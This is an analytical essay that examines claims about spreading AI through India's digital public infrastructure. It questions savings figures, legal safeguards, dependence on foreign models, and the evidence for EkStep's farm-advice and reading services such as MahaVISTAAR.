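The half-trillion-dollar figure in the Fortune essay may be money paid out, mistaken for money saved. In June 2026, the finance ministry said that the government had transferred more than 50 trillion rupees (about 555 billion dollars) directly to citizens and prevented 4.31 trillion rupees in leakage, according to India Tribune's *'Direct Benefit Transfer' transforms welfare delivery*. The transfer total would have been somewhat smaller, and so closer to half a trillion dollars, when the essay came out six months earlier. By August, transfers had reached 52.5 trillion rupees, according to the government magazine New India Samachar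 (2026). The similar amounts suggest that the Fortune figure came from the transfer total, but they do not prove it.

Something similar seems to have happened with an earlier estimate of savings from India's digital identity system. In 2016 the World Bank estimated that the system could save over 11 billion dollars a year, and the government used the figure in the Supreme Court. Anand Venkatanarayanan, an engineer writing in The Wire, traced the footnote to a study that gave 11 billion dollars as the value of payments transferred. The Bank replied that it had extrapolated from two other studies, on cooking gas and smartcards, and had left them out of the footnote. It had applied their reductions in leakage to all central welfare spending, which it put at 70 to 100 billion dollars a year. Venkatanarayanan pointed out that the smartcard study found no fall in government spending. The benefit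 was that more of the money reached the right people.

Even at the disputed rate of 11 billion a year, it would take 45 years to reach Fortune's figure of half a trillion. That figure equals five to seven years of all central welfare spending, going by the Bank's total.

Critics dispute the official savings estimates too. IT for Change objects that nobody can independently verify the savings UIDAI claimed in 2021, and RUPE's *Spurious Claims of Giant Fiscal Savings; Grim Realities* calls the idea of giant savings a "zombie statistic" because it survives every refutation. The Jharkhand survey also raises doubts about the estimates, because the finance ministry counts the removal of fake beneficiaries as a source of savings. If officials elsewhere deleted cards as carelessly as in Jharkhand, some of those savings are food that real families did not get.

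If Maruwada dropped the figure, the authentication counts would still support his claim that Aadhaar spread, but he would have no number for how much good it did.

### No statute sets the safeguards

India's lack of a legal definition of DPI has practical effects, which Rajkotwala and Jadhav illustrate with Digi Yatra, a system that checks in air passengers by facial recognition. The government maintained that passengers' data was stored on their own phones and shared only with the airports. In 2024, technical reporting on the original app alleged that data was also going to Amazon servers associated with the private vendor that built it. Millions of people had used the app by then, and no law had required an independent check before its launch.

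The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not fill this gap. It covers issues such as consent and security once a system is running, but it requires impact assessments and audits only from organisations that the government has named "significant data fiduciaries". An organisation is not named automatically when hundreds of millions of people use its system, so an AI service could reach population scale without anyone outside having tested it. Rajkotwala and Jadhav also note that a finance ministry committee recommended in 2016 that India separate the operation of payment infrastructure from its regulation. The recommendation was not binding, and NPCI still both operates and regulates the infrastructure.

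IT for Change has a more basic objection, about what "public" means. Its researchers think a public system must produce results that citizens value, in a way they can trust and influence, and that open standards that let companies build services are not enough. They cite the pandemic, when people had to register on the CoWIN portal to get vaccinated. One of their interviewees said that registering automatically created a health ID. They also cite Agri Stack, the data system behind the farmer IDs. The agriculture ministry had signed more than ten agreements with private companies for it, but as of January 2025 the ministry had no data governance policy for the system and had barely consulted farmers. The brief relies on two case studies and some interviews, which is too little evidence for its conclusion that the whole strategy fails the public. However, the farming example concerns the same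 kind of records that the government wants its AI advice service to use.

The digital rights group SFLC.in argues in *DPI* that most of India's digital public infrastructure remains closed-source, despite official commitments to open code. It also faults the government for consulting industry on the early systems while neglecting the public.

The best reply to the legal objection comes from the Indian government. Rajagopalan explains in *India's AI Wedding Buffet* that the national AI guidelines of November 2025 are a bet that existing law can handle most AI risks if the authorities enforce it properly and update it where needed. The bet relies on the data protection Act, the older Information Technology Act, and regulators such as the Reserve Bank, which had published a report on AI in finance three months earlier. A general AI law written now might also become outdated.

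This is a reasonable assumption for lending, where the Reserve Bank can order a bank to change its practice. It looks weaker for crop advice or schooling, where no regulator obviously has similar power over a state department. Maruwada has more reason than most to want this gap in oversight closed, since his theory depends on clear accountability.

### The risk of relying on imported models

Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, thinks India is wrong to choose between spreading AI and building its own. In the Carnegie India podcast *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat* (Singh and Ghosh, 2026), she asked what the country would be spreading. She argued that without frontier research, India would supply the data, somebody abroad would turn it into intelligence, and India would buy it back. A foreign supplier could also cut off access in a crisis, after industry,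 schools and hospitals had built their work around the technology. Ghosh admires DPI and wants AI developers to start from a problem, as Aadhaar and UPI did. But she is "dead against diffusion" unless India can control what it spreads.

The United States had just imposed such a cut-off. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned only on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Indian customers presumably lost access for those 19 days like everyone else, though it is unclear whether any Indian public service depended on the models. The risk is relevant to Maruwada's own work because Anthropic belongs to the coalition behind EkStep's diffusion pathways.

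Pramod Varma, who sits with Maruwada on NITI Aayog's expert council, also argues for diffusion. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026) summarises his view that a decade of digital investment brought a billion people into the formal system and left India uniquely placed to spread AI. That is a reason to start now, but it doesn't address the danger of a cut-off.

Kapur and Narayanan offer a better answer. They observe that open-source models often trail the best ones by only a few months and are good enough for most public-interest uses, so governments should adapt those instead of building their own. Once a state has downloaded a model, it can keep running it whatever the US government decides. Maruwada describes Maharashtra's officials asking whether they could switch models. We can reconstruct a reply to Ghosh from these points. The shared parts should be built so that any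 model can plug in, and an open model should always be kept ready.

Ghosh would probably not be satisfied, because she wants models "steeped in our culture and our values", and adapting a foreign model may not achieve that. Kapur and Narayanan, by contrast, call the case for publicly funded domestic models weak. The success of adapting foreign models depends largely on whether their developers keep releasing good open ones, which India does not control, and on a supply of imported chips to run them.

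If foreign developers stopped releasing downloadable models, a farm helpline could keep using the last one it had downloaded and would fall behind only slowly. A software company whose rivals have the newest models would suffer much sooner. Dependence on foreign models is therefore a smaller threat to the public services Maruwada describes than to the national productivity gains he and Chitkara promise in Fortune.

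## What the deployments offered as proof show

EkStep's evidence that AI can spread in the way Maruwada describes comes mostly from one farm advice service in Maharashtra and two services that followed it. These are the first results of a programme to create 100 diffusion pathways by 2030, which EkStep and ten partners launched around the New Delhi summit in February 2026. EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026) lists the partners as Anthropic, the Google Foundation, the Gates Foundation, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya, the Kenyan technology company Qhala, and two think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. A newer version of the page adds IIIT-B, a technology university in Bengaluru, which brings the total to twelve including EkStep, though the figure eleven still appears elsewhere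 on the page.

### What a pathway contains

A pathway consists of a playbook and a toolkit. The playbook records how an organisation got its AI service working, including who had to be involved and which design choices mattered. The toolkit contains things the next organisation can use directly, such as code, data-governance templates, training materials and tests for harmful answers. In a summit session transcribed by Digital Watch, Maruwada compared Maharashtra to Edmund Hillary on Everest and said it would be "rather stupid" for the first climber to come down and remove the route.

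The EkStep Foundation counts a pathway towards the 100 when another organisation could use it as a genuine starting point. This is a sensible standard, but the foundation's page doesn't say who decides whether a pathway meets it, or how many have so far. It says several pathways are live, the Maharashtra one is the most fully documented, and others are on the way.

David Menezes, a director at EkStep, says the programme is now active in twelve countries (StratNewsGlobal, *From Aadhaar to AI*). "Active" could mean many things. In Kenya, for instance, the programme began when Maruwada and Kenyan and Italian officials signed a letter of intent to develop voice-based AI for African farms, clinics and schools (Kenya Ministry of ICT and Digital Economy, *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa*, 2026).

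### A farmer's question, from speech to answer

Mahavistar, the service Maruwada described on the farming panel, is officially spelled MahaVISTAAR. Pawar (2026) explains in *AI Farmer* that a farmer registers with a mobile number and a one-time code, then picks her district and village. In February 2026 the state added a telephone version for people without smartphones, according to FinTech BizNews' *30 Lakh Farmers Accessed Maha-Vistaar AI App* (2026).

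The technical side appears in a July 2025 tender document, IIITB's *RFP Background and Program Overview*, and in the code that OpenAgriNet, the coalition behind the software, has published. Together they give roughly this sequence:

1. The farmer asks her question aloud in Marathi, and software turns the recording into text.
2. Bhashini, the government's language service, translates the text where necessary.
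3. A language model works out what she needs. For advice on growing a crop, it searches guidance from agricultural universities using vector search, which finds passages by their meaning instead of their exact words.
4. For weather, market prices, warehouse space or machinery hire, it sends a request over a network that uses the Beckn protocol. A registry lists the suppliers of each kind of information, and a gateway passes the request to them.
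5. The model writes an answer from what comes back, and software reads it aloud in Marathi.

*OpenAgriNet*, a set of slides by Babu, EkStep's chief operating officer, gives the example of a farmer who asks whether her wheat is at risk of disease this week. The weather office supplies humidity of 82 per cent, temperatures of 18 to 24 degrees and four days of fog. A satellite monitor shows the crop's growth stage and little sign of stress. The national agricultural research council supplies information on the conditions that bring on yellow rust, a fungal disease. The service matches these by district, crop and season, and tells her that the risk of rust is high and that she should inspect the crop on the second or third day and spray if she finds lesions. The slide is an illustration and doesn't record a real call. The weather and satellite data are for her district, and her own field may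 be drier.

Babu wants the model to reason as little as possible and to leave authority with the institutions that supply the data. Menezes adds that farmers therefore know whom to approach if an answer is wrong. This is as close as MahaVISTAAR comes to Aadhaar, where a bank clerk can rely on UIDAI's answer. But UIDAI signs the yes or no itself. In the wheat example, the weather office is responsible for the humidity reading and the research council for the disease thresholds, but a language model combines them into advice for the farmer.

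### An open protocol, but no Aadhaar yet

MahaVISTAAR uses an open protocol, Beckn. IIITB calls the Beckn network the core of the system, and the first phase put five kinds of information on it. But Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker don't appear in the tender document, the description of the published code or Babu's slides. Farmers sign up with a phone number, and the wheat example needs no personal data.

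Aadhaar may be involved indirectly, because the tender document lists a link to AgriStack as an aim. AgriStack has three sets of records, covering village maps, crops sown and farmers, according to an answer to the Parliament of India. *Maharashtra Ranks Second In India Under AgriStack Scheme* (Mhamunkar, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the state had issued 14.4 million Farmer IDs, which connect land records with Aadhaar. Parag Dabhade, chief technology officer of the state's AI and AgriTech Innovation Centre, wants AI to become "an intelligent layer built on top of" DPI, according to GovInsider's *India's Maharashtra state rethinks agritech as an ecosystem, not isolated apps*.

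So far, MahaVISTAAR supports Maruwada's argument that AI can spread by the same method as DPI, but it offers no evidence that an AI service works better by running on Aadhaar or UPI. Its parts are also designed to be replaceable, as is common in DPI. The tender document allows for models from OpenAI or Google, or one hosted by the operator, which eases the worry about foreign suppliers.

### Nine months, three months, three weeks

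EkStep's main evidence for pathways is speed. MahaVISTAAR took nine months to build. Ethiopia's Agricultural Transformation Institute used what Maharashtra had learned and launched a comparable service in three months. Amul, the Indian dairy cooperative, then took three weeks to launch Sarlaben, which advises farmers about their cattle.

The EkStep Foundation wrongly labels Amul's result "97% faster". Launching in three weeks instead of nine months is a cut of about 92 per cent, and a 97 per cent cut would have meant launching in eight days. The same page's figure of 67 per cent for Ethiopia is correct, as is its summary of "over 90%".

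It is unclear what period the nine months cover. IIITB dates the first phase of the project from 4 March to 30 June 2025, and Pawar says the app launched on 21 May, 11 weeks after the start. Compared with 11 weeks, Amul's time is 73 per cent shorter, but Ethiopia's is no shorter. The nine months may include earlier negotiations with government bodies, which EkStep describes as much of the work. They could also run from the launch of the app to the launch of the phone version, which were nine months apart. EkStep doesn't give start and end dates for any of the three projects, so outsiders can't tell whether it timed them in the same way.

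EkStep's description of the Maharashtra deployment as "built from scratch" is also a little generous. Elets eGov places Maharashtra's app within the central government's VISTAAR framework. In 2024, Namita Singh presented plans for an AI farm assistant in five other states, which was also called VISTAAR and was meant to work with Beckn, Bhashini and AgriStack.

Even if all three times are right, factors besides shared knowledge could also have shortened them. Menezes says Amul was fast partly because the team reused safety guardrails and software design from Maharashtra, which is what a pathway is supposed to make possible. The other reason Menezes gives is that Amul's data was already well organised, which had nothing to do with Maharashtra. Amul is also a single cooperative with an existing relationship with its farmers, whereas Maharashtra had to line up 30 partner organisations. The prime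 minister had also asked for the Amul service, which presumably helped with approvals.

Better AI probably played a part. Preparing data was one of the slow parts of the job in Maharashtra, and according to Babu's slides, AI agents can now put an institution's old data into standard formats with little manual effort. A team starting in early 2026 without any playbook would have had better tools for this than Maharashtra's team had a year earlier. EkStep could reply that a better model would not save much time, because the model was the smaller part of the job in Maharashtra, but that reply is weaker if AI also speeds up data preparation.

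Some learning surely carried over, since reusing tested code and guardrails saves work in any software project, but it is unclear how much of the 92 per cent this explains. An adopter with disorganised data and no help from EkStep's staff would be a much better test than Amul.

EkStep also cites the history of the electric dynamo. It says the dynamo took fifty years to bring widespread gains because each adopter had to rediscover how to organise work around it, and it calls the delay "a failure of knowledge sharing". That was part of the cause, but factory owners also had money tied up in buildings and machinery designed for steam, and many waited until these wore out. A playbook would not have shortened that wait. Governments with old computer systems and long supplier contracts may face a similar one.

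### From downloads to harvests

The published figures for MahaVISTAAR's reach are inconsistent. On 20 February 2026, Nilekani said 2.5 million farmers had downloaded the app. Two days later, according to FinTech BizNews, Maharashtra's chief minister said it had "reached" 3 million, and his agriculture minister said 3 million had downloaded it. By March, EkStep was saying that over 3 million of the state's 16 million farmers "now use it". In June, Pawar reported that the app had just passed one million downloads.

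The lower number may come from an app store, since Google's store shows downloads in bands and "1 million+" can mean anything up to five million. Pawar's district figures fit the higher number better. The six districts of the Nagpur division had about 475,000 registrations, and at that rate the state's 36 districts would have about 2.85 million. So 3 million is a believable count of farmers who have signed up.

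Far fewer than 3 million farmers seem to use the service regularly. The tender document set a target of reaching 500,000 farmers every week from July 2025. Menezes says the service now gets roughly 10,000 queries a day, which is at most 70,000 farmers a week, or 14 per cent of the target, even if nobody asks twice. Spread over 3 million farmers, that is one query each every 300 days. Some people may open the app just to read the forecast, and the query count may not include them.

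One detail in Menezes's account does help Maruwada's case. The service received only a few hundred queries a day as a smartphone app, and use rose sharply when EkStep and the state turned it into a helpline for basic phones. The difference suggests that the designers were right to start with farmers who cannot read, and that the app's many downloads had achieved little on their own.

EkStep says Amul's Sarlaben launched "serving 3.6 million farmers", but elsewhere it gives the same number for all farmers in the Amul system, so the figure is the number who could use the service. NITI Aayog's article on the national farm service, *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*, has the same problem. The number in its title is higher than the article's own estimate of 110 million landowning farmers in India. EkStep gives no number of users for Ethiopia.

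None of these numbers measures whether anyone grew or earned more. Dabhade, whose centre works on MahaVISTAAR, says, "The question isn't simply how many farmers are accessing or downloading the app." He would rather know whether the advice leads to better decisions, higher productivity or better livelihoods. EkStep cites no independent evaluation of the services in Maharashtra, in Ethiopia or at Amul on any of these measures.

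MahaVISTAAR appears in a government casebook on farm AI from the IndiaAI Mission, whose selection committee rejected entries without measurable results. But the organisations that submitted entries are responsible for the accuracy of their own figures, and the committee included the managing director of Dabhade's centre. Inclusion therefore shows that the state reported results, but not that an outsider confirmed them.

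Other AI farm services have a little more evidence. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports on five early versions in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A study of 800 farmers found a net promoter score of about 60, meaning the share who would warmly recommend the service exceeded the share who would not by about 60 percentage points. That score is high, but farmers can like a service that doesn't improve their yields. Researchers have run randomised trials of older phone advice services in India, so a trial of MahaVISTAAR is feasible. The state could, for example, promote the helpline in randomly chosen villages first, then compare harvests and pesticide spending across villages after a season or two.

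### Is technology 30 per cent of the job?

EkStep says technology makes up only about 30 per cent of what an AI service needs to reach scale, and that the other 70 per cent is data readiness, language support, changes to people's jobs, accountability and backing from the whole organisation. If that is right, it strongly supports Maruwada's claim that adoption is the hard part.

EkStep attributes the figure to the Use Case Adoption Framework, which Kapoor and Lall set out in their article for Carnegie India. The framework defines each use of AI by who will use it, what problem it solves and what it would take to move from a pilot to a full service. The next step is to compare many uses and separate what is specific to each from what recurs. Five needs recur: usable data, languages, voice, changes to work, and guardrails. The idea behind the toolkits is that an organisation that has met one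 of these needs can pass its solution on.

The article doesn't include the 30 per cent figure, a count of cases, or a method for dividing success into shares. According to the EkStep page, "hundreds" of cases were examined for the framework, while the notes to a podcast with Kapoor and Lall put the number at more than 1,000 in 25 countries. Menezes gives the 30 per cent as his own estimate, and he applies it only to the AI model, not to technology as a whole.

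Speech recognition in Marathi dialects is technology, and so are most of the pipelines that bring in weather and price data, but EkStep puts language support and data readiness in the 70 per cent. Counting those two categories as technology could easily raise its share above half. It is also unclear whether the shares refer to money, time or reasons for failure.

The evidence is also somewhat circular. Kapoor and Lall quote Maruwada to explain why AI projects stall, and EkStep then cites their framework as confirmation. The claim that technology is 30 per cent of the job is best read as a rule of thumb from people who have built these services. Their experience carries some weight, and choosing a model probably was the easier part in Maharashtra, but that doesn't show that the same figure holds in a hospital or a tax office.

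### Bhashini and the reading programme

Bhashini supplies part of that language support. In Swissnex's *Language AI Helps Include People Across Digital, Language and Literacy Divides*, Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, describes it as a stack built on recordings and text in each language. Bhashini collected some of this material by sending people to find speakers and transcribe what they said. Developers train language models on the material, a platform makes the models available to other software, and start-ups or government departments build services on top. Each of India's 22 official languages gets its own dataset and model, and Bhashini can add others. With EkStep, it has helped make a model for Bhili, a tribal language spoken in Maharashtra.

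Like Maruwada, Nag favours releasing early and improving from feedback. He argues that a team that waited for a perfect system would never reach 1.4 billion people. He is probably right, but he gives no error rates for any language and cites no independent evaluation. Errors could be serious in a farm service, because if the software mishears the name of a pest, the language model may give a fluent answer that is correct for a different pest. EkStep says the Maharashtra team caught problems such as wrong dosage advice before launch, but it has not published how often they still occur.

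The reading programme, ASL, runs in government schools in Telangana and Karnataka. Menezes says a computer listens to a child read aloud, flags pronunciation mistakes and makes the next passage easier or harder. The programme also covers mathematics. EkStep designed it to run offline or on local servers because many schools have poor connections, so it can hardly depend on a live Aadhaar check.

The method is plausible, since a teacher with a full class cannot listen to every child read every day. But Menezes gives no figures for how many children use it or how much they have learned, and he cites no independent evaluation. Speech software tends to do worse with children than with adults, and it could mark a regional accent as a mistake. A fair trial would give an ordinary reading test to children in similar schools with and without the programme. The software's own scores would not be enough,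 because a child can improve at the exercise without reading any better.
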